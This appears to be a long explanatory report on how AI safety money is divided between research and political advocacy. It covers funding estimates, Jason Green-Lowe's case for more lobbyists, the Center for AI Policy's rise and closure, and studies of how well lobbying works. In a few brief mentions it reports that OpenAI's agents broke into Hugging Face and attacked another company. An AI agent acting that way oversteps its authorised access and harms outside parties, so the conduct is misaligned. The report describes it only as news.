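Williams also estimated the share of AI safety money that goes to direct advocacy, by which he meant roughly the work that 501(c)(4)s do. The public grants he found came to less than 2% of the total. He assumed the real share was higher, because funders leave political grants off their lists and individuals give privately. He was 90% confident that it was between 1% and 15%.

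The often-quoted figure of 2.5% comes from a person familiar with AI safety funding, who guessed, when Williams asked, that between 1% and 10% of AI safety spending goes to direct advocacy, with 2.5% most likely. Williams estimated total AI safety spending at about $800 million a year, within a range of $400 million to $2 billion. At 2.5%, direct advocacy would receive about $20 million a year.

This estimate is extremely uncertain. Its ranges allow for direct advocacy spending anywhere from $4 million (1% of $400 million) to $300 million (15% of $2 billion). Williams wanted donors to give more to advocacy and had worked for a group that closed for lack of money, but he acknowledged that his method was rough. His figures show at most that direct advocacy was a small part of the field's spending in 2025. At $20 million, it would have received about an eighth of what Coefficient alone spent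 on technical safety.

The estimate is also out of date, so the 2.5% figure may not hold for 2026. Public First Action had raised $80 million by mid-2026. Only $20 million of that came from Anthropic, and the remaining $60 million is three times Williams's estimate for the whole field in a year. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reported that the group keeps most of its donors' names private, so it is unclear how much of the $60 million came from AI safety donors. Much of the money also went into an election, which happens only every two years, so it isn't directly comparable to an annual estimate.

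Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, estimated that US AI governance had three full-time researchers for every advocate, while Williams thought five to one was more realistic. Green-Lowe's ratio would make advocates a quarter of these people, compared with Williams's estimate of 2.5% of the money. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because Green-Lowe left out technical researchers, who receive a large part of AI safety funding, and Williams left out much of the advocacy that charities do.

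A donor can't determine the right balance from either ratio, because one report could supply many advocates with arguments, or one advocate could use the work of a dozen researchers. Green-Lowe's case for changing the balance also depends on his claim that good policy ideas already exist and lack only people to promote them.

### The lobbying comparison

In 2026, one appeal to donors compared $310,000 of federal lobbying by "the biggest AI safety c4" in 2025 with over $100 million of lobbying by the AI industry. The c4 is the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the nonprofit that organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk. It is probably not the biggest, since Williams credited ARI with the largest team in the field. Federal filings could confirm the $310,000, but the comparison has several problems even if that amount is correct.

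Organisations that lobby the federal government have to report their lobbying spending every quarter. They list the issues they lobbied on but don't divide the spending among them. A company that spends $1 million lobbying on taxes, immigration and AI reports only the total, so outsiders can't tell how much went to AI.

The industry figure seems to be based on the income of lobbying firms, which earned almost $92 million from AI-related work in the first three quarters of 2025. At that rate, they would have earned about $123 million over the year. But not all their clients were AI companies. More than 500 organisations lobbied on AI in the first half of 2025, and a hospital group or a film studio may want quite different policies from those OpenAI wants. Calling all this money "AI industry" lobbying therefore exaggerates what AI developers spent through these firms, though the firms' income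 also doesn't include what companies spent on in-house lobbyists.

The figure for the safety side is too narrow because it covers only one organisation, while ARI, Encode, the AI Policy Network and others also lobby Congress. Federal reports also leave out most spending to persuade the public and lobbying of state legislatures, where AI safety groups have been especially active. These gaps help explain why Williams's figure of $20 million for direct advocacy is so much higher than the lobbying reported by one of the best-known groups.

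Spending by eight of the largest technology, AI and social media companies is a better guide to the imbalance. Together they spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, or about $320,000 for each day Congress was in session, which is roughly what the Action Fund reportedly spent in a year. Only part of this money concerned AI, since most of these companies also lobby on subjects such as competition and privacy. But even if ten safety groups had each spent $310,000 in the year, their total would have been only $3.1 million. The industry therefore has a very large advantage, although the ratio of more than 300 to 1 implied by the appeal is not a sound measure of it.

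### Why are the funders cautious?

After talking to people who knew the funders, Williams concluded that most set a much higher bar for advocacy than for research. He had initially believed that funders opposed advocacy in general, but came to think that few did. A clumsy advocate may put off a congressional office that better advocates need, or help make AI safety a partisan issue, while a bad research project usually wastes only its own budget.

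An Open Philanthropy staff member, writing in a personal capacity, similarly said that some advocacy seemed exciting but was not right for Open Philanthropy to fund. The staff member wanted people to do what they were already good at, such as former congressional staff meeting current ones, and was very nervous about short-term victories won with bad arguments. Muehlhauser gave a different reason for favouring research. His team was unsure how large the various risks from AI were, when they might arrive and what would reduce them, so it had put most of its money into training people and building basic knowledge, and less into campaigns for particular measures.

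General support also leaves the choice of campaigns to the grantee. In June 2026, two members of Congress published a draft bill that would have turned the most ambitious state AI safety laws into federal law in exchange for preempting many state laws on AI development. According to Leicht in *The Flood*, ARI ran advertisements against one of them, Representative Lori Trahan, that attacked preemption and ignored the bill's safety provisions. Leicht liked the draft and thought the advertisements might scare other politicians away from such compromises. A funder who agreed with him would have reason to regret supporting ARI, but one who thought the safety provisions didn't justify preemption might welcome the advertisements.

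Williams accepted that advocacy needs a higher bar than research, but thought funders had set it too high. He doubted that safety groups compete much for officials' attention, since one good meeting can lead to others. His example was Representative Bill Foster, who attended a demonstration of AI risks and later went to other AI safety events. Foster is a physicist and may have been interested anyway. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the bar is too high, because funders rarely publish their reasons for turning a group down. Muehlhauser said most guesses he had heard about why his team turned groups down were wrong.

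Reputation also matters, at least to Good Ventures. In 2024 it withdrew from several areas that made up less than 5% of its giving. Moskovitz explained that grants take his time and energy as well as money, and that he wanted to keep these for causes he was convinced of. He said, for example, that he worried about retribution for his and his wife's national political work, but was willing to accept that because he believed in the work. A donor like him may turn down a well-run advocacy group because he doesn't want to defend it in public.

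Muehlhauser noted that, for reputational reasons, some grantees prefer donors without Good Ventures' connections to AI companies. Good Ventures' founders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, tried to reduce this concern in early 2025 by moving their stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle. Forbes India estimated that the stake was worth $500 million in mid-November 2025.

A shortage of good applicants would also explain low spending. Muehlhauser said his team had searched for right-of-centre projects for years and found only a few that met its standard. Leicht counts only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups in Washington. He argues that a new group needs time to recruit respected political staff, test its messages and earn officials' trust, so donors cannot create one just before they need it.

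Other evidence suggests the opposite. Zvi struggled to find worthy applications in his first round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021, but in 2025 he saw more strong ones than the fund could fully support. These applications came from all the fields it funds, not only advocacy. A British lobbyist with five or six years of experience who wanted to move into AI safety reported seeing only one or two suitable openings in six to twelve months. This is a single case, but it suggests that some capable people are available but nobody has the money to hire them.

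Funders have also helped to create the shortage. Williams counted more than ten fellowships that train AI safety researchers and none specifically for advocacy, although Open Philanthropy had said it would consider proposals for one. Coefficient knows that early money can produce good applicants later. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a research training programme. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme now trains around 100 at a time. Leicht wants established funders to start new political groups in a similar way, before AI company employees begin to give on a large scale. They may have little time left, since Anthropic has already gone public, according to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026).

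Green-Lowe's own explanation is that grantmakers favour research because most of them used to be researchers. In 2025 he examined the public biographies and LinkedIn profiles of staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic Ventures, another funder. He found one person with clear experience of political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with a little experience. He counted each borderline case as half an advocate and each of the ten as 15% of one:

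1 + (5 × 0.5) + (10 × 0.15) = 5 advocates

He also found 15 people with mainly academic or similar research backgrounds. To these he added half of each borderline case and half of three people from the group of ten:

15 + (5 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.5) = 19 researchers

The result is 3.8 researchers for every advocate. It depends heavily on the five borderline cases, some of which were vacancies that Longview had yet to fill. The ratio would fall to 2.2 if all five counted fully as advocates and rise to 8.6 if they counted fully as researchers. Researchers are the majority either way, partly because Green-Lowe classed policy work at a Washington think tank as research unless the person had also tried to persuade others to adopt a political position.

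Several funders corrected errors in Green-Lowe's draft, but he thought none of them answered the main criticism. Most at least occasionally consult outside political experts. Green-Lowe replied that some of these advisers were junior and that grantmakers could ignore them without facing consequences. One grant manager warned that public complaints like his would make it harder to recruit people with political experience.

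The census does not show that research backgrounds cause funders to neglect advocacy. A field that mostly funds research will mostly have researchers to hire, so causation could run the other way. The census is least informative about the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has the strongest record of supporting advocacy, because Green-Lowe left out the fund's anonymous recommenders. Coefficient's record on housing is also hard to reconcile with a general bias against advocacy. It was the first major funder of the YIMBY movement, which campaigns for laws that allow more homes, and it counts that movement's legislative victories among its biggest successes.

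Coefficient has also changed who makes these decisions. It hired a governance specialist in April 2025, which Green-Lowe welcomed as a modest start. In July 2026 it put Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, in charge of its US AI policy work. He is hiring grantmakers and "policy entrepreneurs", according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). His grants over the next few years will test Green-Lowe's theory better than the census did. If grantmakers' backgrounds were the main obstacle, Coefficient should soon fund noticeably more advocacy.

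## Can research change AI policy without paid advocates?

Green-Lowe's complaint about grantmakers rests on his view that research on AI policy changes very little unless advocates take it to the people who write laws. He argued this in seven posts published in 2025, which he summarised in *An Activist View of AI Governance*. He had an interest in the conclusion because his own group, the Center for AI Policy, was running out of money for lobbying, but his argument has several steps that can each be checked.

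### The argument

AI companies have an incentive to release risky models early. Green-Lowe thinks the people involved already understand this problem, so another paper about it will not change what any company does.

Green-Lowe then argues that only law can fix the incentives. He has little faith in voluntary standards, because one holdout could cause a disaster and companies face almost no penalty for breaking their word. He says OpenAI, for example, broke a promise to devote a fifth of its computing power to safety research. He prefers acts of Congress to executive orders and state laws. A new president can cancel an executive order, as happened to Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, and Congress can override state laws but rarely repeals its own.

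Another argument for paid advocates is that policy ideas, unlike technical ones, don't spread by themselves. Engineers want AI systems that follow instructions reliably, so they adopt a good safety technique soon after it is invented. But a good regulation costs some people or companies money, and they fight it. Green-Lowe counted 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, and concluded that no serious AI bill could get through Congress without the companies noticing.

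A bill with no opponents can still fail for lack of attention. The Nucleic Acid Screening Act of 2024 would have provided $5 million to work out how laboratories that sell synthetic DNA should check their customers, to stop terrorists from ordering the parts of a weapon designed with AI. The Center for AI Policy was the only organisation listed as endorsing it. Green-Lowe believes Congress takes such silence as a sign that the experts aren't worried.

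He illustrates the shortage of attention with a rough calculation. A congressional staffer who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas has 500 hours for technology. If technology includes 20 topics, AI gets 25 hours. If 25 AI proposals are in circulation, each gets one hour, and interruptions reduce that to 20 or 30 minutes. Williams later cited this last figure as a staffer's yearly time for all of AI, but it is the time for each of 25 proposals, so the total he gave is too low by a factor of 25. The inputs are guesses, and AI probably takes up more of a staffer's year now than it did in 2025.

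Green-Lowe's own meetings are better evidence that offices lacked basic knowledge. In December 2024 he met people from at least five offices who were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. In April 2025 the director of a congressman's district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is. Gaps like these can be filled without new research.

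### Does the arithmetic favour advocates?

Green-Lowe argues that the expected value of the field's policy work is roughly Q × P, where Q is the quality of its ideas and P is the power of its advocacy. If P is close to zero, better ideas achieve almost nothing.

This is true, but it supports a weaker conclusion than he wants. If Q and P each grow in proportion to the people working on them, and a share *x* of those people do research, the value is proportional to *x*(1 − *x*), which is highest when *x* is one half. At his estimate of about three researchers for every advocate, *x* is 0.75 and the product is 0.19. An even split would raise it by a third, to 0.25. But three advocates for every researcher would also give 0.19.

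Green-Lowe wants more advocates than researchers partly because he sees research as support work, just as a surveyor is valuable to a crew of a thousand builders but nearly useless to a crew of two. He ranks policy work by its distance from the decision. Officials who make and enforce rules are at zero, advocates at one, people who draft bills at two, people who comment on proposals at three, and people who write about general questions at four. He says most AI policy research is at three or four and has no effect if any link between it and the decision is missing.

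However, the ranking treats policymaking as a single sequence of steps, and influence often skips some of them. An official who reads a general report on AI and biological weapons may draft a rule without ever meeting an advocate. The rest of Green-Lowe's case therefore depends on the empirical claim that the field already has far more good ideas than it can promote.

### The "orphaned" policies

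To support that claim, he listed eleven "orphaned" policies that researchers had proposed but nobody, as far as he knew, had fully worked out. They include a clause in company charters that would share out enormous AI profits, and an antitrust waiver that would let rival developers agree on safety standards. Some have made progress since then.

One was a hotline for AI emergencies, modelled on the Cold War link between Washington and Moscow. Lawfare, a national security law publication, and the Brookings Institution, a think tank, had published the idea in 2024. Green-Lowe found no plan for staffing the line or telling real callers from deepfakes. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The announcement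 came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so events may have done more to advance the idea than the article or any lobbyist did.

Another was *structured access*, which lets outside researchers examine a company's AI models without getting a copy. Green-Lowe wanted somebody to define the minimum terms and write a pledge for companies to sign. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). These commitments cover part of what Green-Lowe asked for and came without a law, although he would point out that a company can withdraw a promise.

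Compute monitoring, or keeping track of who holds large numbers of advanced AI chips, already had supporters in 2025. Green-Lowe himself noted that Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require export-controlled chips to have a way to verify their location. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was also working on location verification. He thought these efforts lacked an explanation of how the verification would work and an estimate of what it would cost.

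That is a research question, as are many of the other gaps on his list. The Center for AI Policy liked the idea of compulsory insurance for AI developers but never settled how much cover to require or what it should include. A proposed ban on small autonomous weapons needs a weight limit, and the usual figure of 400 grams seems to come from an 1868 declaration about exploding bullets. Lobbyists cannot fill these gaps, so the list is better evidence for funding applied research and drafting than for funding more meetings on Capitol Hill. A charity could do much of this work without using up its lobbying allowance.

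One reader replied that any field should propose far more policies than it drafts, because many ideas prove impractical or harmful on closer inspection. Green-Lowe didn't mind a surplus of ideas but objected to how the field spends its time, since having an idea should be quick and turning it into a bill is slow.

Green-Lowe's own experience shows what people can learn by drafting bills. When his group wrote one to create a new AI safety office, congressional staff kept asking which department would run it. NIST, the federal standards agency, was the obvious choice, but its employees said they did not want to enforce anything. Green-Lowe says nobody would have learned this from the academic literature. The group concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new regulatory office, which Senator Mitt Romney also proposed in December 2024.

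### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy tried to put the argument into practice. Green-Lowe describes its mission as openly urging Congress to pass strong AI safety legislation. The group, a 501(c)(4), began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. It averaged about six full-time employees and never had more than ten.

Its main document was a model bill, the Responsible AI Act, first published in April 2024. Private auditors would examine the most advanced AI systems, and a small federal office would check the audits and could block a system's release. People who together suffered at least $1 billion in damage from an AI disaster could sue. The government would also collect reports on large sales of AI chips and get emergency powers over a system that was escaping human control. In 2025 the group revised the bill to appeal to Republicans by relying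 more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. The group did not ask for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because staffers met that request with blank stares and soon ended the meeting.

By May 2025 the group had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, hosted 20 events and published 14 research papers. Green-Lowe writes that it met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. Over two years, 406 meetings would cover only about 50 people at that rate, so he must mean either a small number of people or a pace that the group reached late. Meetings are also weak evidence of influence because, as Green-Lowe admits, offices will often see even an unwelcome group once or twice to avoid giving offence.

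Accepted edits are stronger evidence of influence. Three offices accepted the group's suggested changes to their draft bills, including giving a safety office more power and protecting the financial independence of its officials. None of the three bills passed. Green-Lowe blames an unusually unproductive Congress, and nearly all bills fail. He did not name the offices because that would breach Washington etiquette, so outsiders cannot check how much the edits mattered or whether staff would have made similar changes anyway.

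The group also endorsed two candidates for Congress who had promised to work on AI safety. One of them, Representative Tom Kean Jr., later wrote to the heads of AI companies to ask about their voluntary security commitments. The letter's language resembled the group's candidate questionnaire, so the group may well have influenced it, but the letter did not oblige the companies to do anything.

The group raised money easily at first. In 2024 several donors gave six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe needed about an hour to raise a new employee's yearly pay and about 80 hours to find the employee. In 2025 the group's funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and several others turned it down. Some told Green-Lowe that they had more promising options or no longer thought politics was an effective way to promote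 AI safety. Others had heard from third parties that the group was not worth funding. None gave him a specific criticism of its work. In May 2025 the group had about $150,000 left and was spending $133,000 a month, and it closed that year.

Williams, who had been a research fellow there, at first put more of the blame on funders, but people who knew them persuaded him that the group's own mistakes had mattered more than he thought. It had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. This fits Green-Lowe's account that he wrote the legislation, managed the team, did the hiring and, until October 2024, wrote every funding application.

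When asked whether the work had made a difference, Williams said "we don't really know". He thought the group's main purpose was to build contacts that would matter once Congress was ready to act. Green-Lowe believed that safety advocates had already wasted one such moment in spring 2023, when warnings from AI scientists and executives alarmed Congress but the advocates had no bill to offer. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 may have been another, but by then the group no longer existed. Its few newcomers got their wording into draft bills within two years, but it is unclear whether another five years of the same work would have produced a law.

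### Did quiet work achieve more?

Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker, shared part of Green-Lowe's diagnosis. He thought the greatest obstacle was a lack of political will, and he wanted people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone to say so loudly and often. But he believed most concrete progress had come from dozens of people who worked for years, mostly out of public view. His examples included the network of government AI safety institutes, the European Union's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI, AI companies' own safety policies, and US export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. He considered public argument a small part of the work, and doubted it could achieve much more while AI had caused few deaths and automated little of the economy.

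This is a good reason to doubt that the field's greatest need is publicity. It is a weaker reason not to pay advocates, because work done out of public view is often advocacy too. Somebody has to persuade officials that export controls are worth the trouble, and the Center for AI Policy also did most of its work in private meetings.

Muehlhauser's examples are a stronger objection to Green-Lowe's focus on Congress. American agencies wrote the export controls under existing law, governments set up the safety institutes by executive decision, and companies adopted their own safety policies. None of this required a new act of Congress. California and New York have also passed AI safety laws since Green-Lowe wrote. A donor who fully accepted Green-Lowe's argument would have overlooked many of these changes, as well as the chance to support people who work inside government. However, Muehlhauser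 did not try to show how much donors contributed to any of these measures.

### Can good research do the advocate's job?

Some people in the field think the most useful advocacy looks a lot like research. If only specialists can follow an argument about AI risk, a clear and rigorous account lets officials and academics test the argument for themselves, and some of them will then advocate for it.

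80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* includes three donor-supported projects among the field's most influential work: a graph by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, of how long a task these systems can complete; *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop over a few years; and the campaign against a moratorium on state AI laws. The graph and the scenario reached a wide audience and changed what people talked about, which is valuable but hard to connect to any particular law. The campaign opposed a specific measure, which the Senate voted down.

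Green-Lowe replies that researchers make poor part-time advocates. By his estimate, if 200 researchers each spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and were half as effective as professionals, they would add the equivalent of only 10 full-time advocates to the about 56 already working in the United States. He is probably right that people get better at lobbying with practice, but his estimate leaves out credibility. A committee may listen more closely to a scientist who ran a test than to a lobbyist who read about it. The Center for AI Policy published papers partly because the credibility they brought made staffers more willing to accept a meeting.

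*Best practices already exist*, an essay based on meetings in European and multilateral institutions, argues, as Green-Lowe does, that political will is scarcer than ideas. It estimates that AI safety advocacy is about a hundredth the size of the movement against climate change. It also describes about ten civil society organisations that privately believed AI could threaten humanity's survival, yet signed a joint document that did not name a single risk. Those organisations were already involved, and paying for more advocates would not have helped if the newcomers had been just as reluctant to say what they thought.

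### Would companies act without a law?

Another reader of Green-Lowe's series argued that if researchers found a cheap way to make AI safe, companies would use it, because safe products sell better and shareholders can't profit if AI kills them. The reader thought looking for such a method was more likely to succeed than trying to out-lobby an industry that would soon raise hundreds of billions of dollars.

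Green-Lowe agreed about technical research and said he objected only to policy research. This concession matters to donors because technical work receives a large part of AI safety money. His argument does not show that a grant to a lobbying group does more good than a grant to a laboratory that studies how to control AI systems.

The objection also applies only when safety measures place little burden on developers. No technique removes the burden of a two-month delay for testing. Green-Lowe claimed in 2025 that no developer was able and willing to hold a model back for even three weeks to test it properly. This is no longer true. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). But it did so after its agents had attacked another company and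 while politicians were investigating. One decision under that much pressure is weak evidence that every developer would do the same without it.

### Which version survives?

Policy research can have an effect without paid lobbyists. Agencies, foreign governments and AI companies have all taken up ideas that began as research, sometimes with no visible campaign behind them.

There is a much better case for a narrower claim, that if a policy would cost powerful companies money, somebody has to turn it into legal text, take it to the officials who can adopt it, and keep working on it until they decide. Publishing a report does none of this. A lobbyist could do this work, but so could a researcher who briefs committees or a specialist on an agency's staff. A donor considering a grant for policy research can ask the applicant who will do it. Getting a bill through Congress against the industry's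 opposition will usually require professional advocates.

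## How well does money spent on lobbying and advocacy work?

Political scientists who study lobbying have found that the side with more money wins only a little more often than its opponents, and that blocking a change is much easier than making one. A small effect can still justify a large donation if the law matters enough. Almost none of this research is about AI, and much of it is about companies protecting their profits.

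### Does the richer side win?

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues for about four years each, from trade with China to Medicaid payments for social workers in nursing homes. Accounts of lobbying usually start from famous victories, so the researchers looked for a fairer sample. They picked organisations at random from federal lobbying records, giving the most active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each which issue he or she had worked on most recently. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002.

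After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues. After four years, it still had not changed on 58. The researchers classed 27 of the 40 changes as significant and 13 as modest. A commentator at the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, thought that change on 40% of issues was a very good record by Washington's standards.

Baumgartner and colleagues found that money was a poor predictor of which side won. The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52% of the issues where they could compare the sides, and the side that gave more to candidates did so on 47%. Resources of all kinds explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

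One reason is that rich groups often faced other rich groups, and most coalitions included both rich and poor members. One side had a large advantage in resources on only 19 issues. The richer side succeeded on six of the seven issues where it was defending existing policy and five of the twelve where it wanted change.

The researchers also estimated how a side's chance of success within two years changes when it moves from the 20th to the 80th percentile in resources relative to its opponents. The chance rose from 76% to 94% for sides defending existing policy, and from 17% to 32% for sides that wanted change. These figures may exaggerate the effect of money, since groups tend to spend more where they expect to win. For sides that wanted change, the advantage was no longer statistically significant after four years.

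The president's position mattered more. The estimated chance of a policy change within two years was 24% when the administration was not defending existing policy and 6% when it was. In one dispute, AIDS campaigners backed a proposal to get cheap generic drugs to Africa. One of their groups, ACT UP, had no lobbyists and claimed to have no paid staff, while the drug industry's trade association was among the richest lobbies in Washington. Congress dropped the proposal, but Bill Clinton adopted it by executive order.

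For AI safety donors, the results suggest that defending a state AI law against federal preemption should be easier than passing a new federal law, especially one the White House opposes. The weak link between money and success is less reassuring, because technology companies outspend safety groups so heavily that AI may resemble the 19 lopsided issues more than the other 79. But AI companies disagree about regulation, and business interests were on both sides of most issues in the study. The study's data are more than twenty years old.

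Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that a small top tier of established interest groups influences policy, even though total spending by opposing sides tends to cancel out. If so, a new group cannot gain that kind of influence just by raising its budget for a year or two.

### What does a lobbying dollar buy?

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, estimated how lobbying money affects a policy's chance of becoming law. She tracked 538 energy policies from bill to bill through the Congress of 2007 and 2008. A tax credit for solar energy, for example, failed as part of an energy bill but passed as part of the bank bailout. Of the 538 policies, 45 (8.4%) became law.

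Since companies report only their total lobbying expenses, Kang used a mathematical model to infer how much they spent on each policy. In the model, four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) each spend money on a policy until another dollar would no longer pay for itself.

On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points, or one outcome in 2,000. Supporters and opponents partly offset each other, but the effect was small even when only one side lobbied. The table gives Kang's estimates for a coalition lobbying unopposed, in the situation where its money would have the most effect.

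| Spending | Change in the chance of enactment if the coalition supports the policy | Change if it opposes the policy |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | +0.005 points | −0.12 points |
| $66,000 | +0.017 points | −0.40 points |
| $3 million | +0.05 points | −1.19 points |

Kang estimates that $3 million spent opposing a policy can lower its chances by 1.2 points, though the summary describes this only as a change in its chances. The estimate for promoting a policy is about 24 times smaller. This gap is uncertain, because the margin of error for the opposition estimate includes zero, and the gap may disappear under another version of the model.

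Lobbying was still profitable, with average returns of 137 to 152%, because the policies were worth so much to the companies. In a shorter article, *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment but very valuable returns* (2015), Kang estimated that the policies were worth over $400 billion in total to the major oil companies, which spent $160 million on lobbying.

These returns are private profits, so they do not show that a philanthropist's lobbying would benefit the public. But a small increase in a law's chances can also be worth paying for if a donor thinks an AI law would prevent enormous harm. The 0.05-point estimate may be too low for AI safety groups, because Kang studied only policies already introduced in Congress and left out any influence on what gets introduced. The Center for AI Policy did much of its work at that earlier stage. But a new group may get less for its money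 than an oil company with decades of contacts.

### Access and agreement

A lobbyist first needs a meeting with someone who has influence. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested whether political donations make this easier. They worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. It asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of them campaign donors. It told randomly chosen offices that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents.

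Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the visitors were donors. The visitors were not famous or especially rich, and Kalla and Broockman suspect that big donors get even better access. Some offices may have responded to the mention of donations because it suggested that the group cared strongly about the bill, rather than because of the money itself. The experiment measured access, so it does not show that any legislator changed position as a result.

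*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with real lobbyists in two state legislatures, testing whether lobbying changes legislators' positions. In the first, the lobbyist, a disabled veteran who knew many of the legislators, briefed a random selection of them in person on bills to help veterans. A member of the legislature's own staff gave other legislators the same information. The staffer's briefings raised the share of legislators who publicly backed a bill by about 4 percentage points, while the veteran's had no detectable effect.

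The other three experiments concerned money for colleges and students. The lobbyists emailed research or economic forecasts to legislators and asked them to support the programmes on Twitter. This had no detectable effect either, and in the last experiment no legislator posted the requested message.

The first experiment compared one veteran with one staffer, so their personalities may explain some of the difference. The result still gives some support to programmes like the Horizon Institute's, which place experts inside government. Camp and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which lobbyists won over legislators' staff by taking them to dinner, but not by meeting them in the capitol building.

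Expert lobbyists might have more influence on AI than on veterans' issues or student aid, because legislators know less about AI. The experiments also began after the bills were written, so they could not detect influence on a bill's wording. A null result for an emailed fact sheet is weak evidence about the effect of a lobbyist who spends months helping an office draft a law.

Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement*, studied what happened to bills in Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, where interest groups' positions on individual bills are public. Existing policy tended to stay in place when lobbying was heavy, much as Baumgartner and colleagues found in Washington. The study was not an experiment, so this pattern may arise because groups lobby hardest on bills that are already in trouble.

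### Persuading voters

Some advocacy money is spent on persuading the public, including voters at election time. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), Kalla and Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments in which campaigns contacted some voters but not similar ones. On average, the contact had no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. The paper's nine new experiments also found no effect on average.

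Campaigns did persuade some people months before an election, but the effect usually wore off by election day. Careful targeting could help. Working America, a union-backed group, ran early experiments to find out which voters were persuadable, then concentrated on similar people. In one state, this gained it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than relying on polls and intuition would have.

These averages apply to contests between a Democrat and a Republican, where most people vote for their usual party regardless of canvassing. Candidates in a party primary share a label, so voters can't use it to choose between them and campaigns have more room to persuade. AI groups have spent heavily in primaries, so zero would be a poor estimate of what that money achieved. The experiments also measured votes for candidates, which may be harder to change than opinions about an unfamiliar subject like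 AI.

### Three precedents

In 2009 and 2010, American donors paid for large campaigns on two of Barack Obama's priorities. Levine's *how to evaluate advocacy* contrasts the campaign for health care reform, which produced a major law, with the one on global warming, which did not.

The largest donor on health care was Atlantic Philanthropies, Chuck Feeney's foundation. It gave more than $25 million to Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups that organised support for reform across the country. Atlantic could pay for the coalition's lobbying because it operated from Bermuda, outside the rules for American foundations. In March 2010 the House passed the Affordable Care Act by 219 votes to 212.

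The vote was so close that Atlantic could plausibly claim its money made the difference, but so could the unions, the party's leaders and the drug companies that had agreed to support reform. The coalition lost one of its main demands, a government insurance plan that would compete with private insurers.

The climate campaign wanted a cap-and-trade law, under which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. Environmental groups negotiated the plan with large companies, hoping that business support would bring in Republicans. The House passed a bill by 219 to 212 in June 2009, but Senate leaders gave up on it in July 2010 without holding a vote.

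Theda Skocpol, a Harvard political scientist, compared the two campaigns in a 2013 report. She argued that the environmental groups had relied too much on bargaining among insiders. They had few organised supporters in the states to press senators, and they failed to see how far Republican voters and activists had turned against climate policy. Health Care for America Now, by contrast, had built a network outside Washington that kept pressure on wavering Democrats.

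Her explanation is plausible, but the two bills differed in other ways. Obama put health care first, and several Democratic senators came from states that depended on coal. The climate bill also faced strong opposition. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated that lobbying by all sides reduced its chances by 13 percentage points, a far larger effect than Kang's average. Firms that expected to lose money lobbied more effectively than firms that expected to gain, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. An AI bill that threatens a few very rich companies could face similarly effective opposition, even if many other businesses would benefit from it.

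The John M. Olin Foundation influenced policy without lobbying. To promote free markets, it spent tens of millions of dollars between the 1970s and 2005 on law and economics, a field that judges legal rules by their economic effects. The money funded professors, students and research centres at leading law schools.

It also supported a programme that taught economics to federal judges, almost half of whom eventually attended. The economists Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu compared judges' decisions before and after the course, and found that afterwards they ruled against regulatory agencies more often and made more conservative decisions in economic cases. Few philanthropic efforts to change policy have such good evidence.

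The Olin example supports funding ideas and education, but the foundation operated for about three decades. Donors who expect dangerous AI systems within a few years may not have time for a similar project, though they could copy parts of it, such as courses for judges or congressional staff.

### Why is advocacy hard to evaluate?

Nobody can test whether the 2010 health care law would have passed without Atlantic's money. In a 2011 article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt contrasted advocacy with services such as job training, where a funder can compare people who received the service with similar people who did not.

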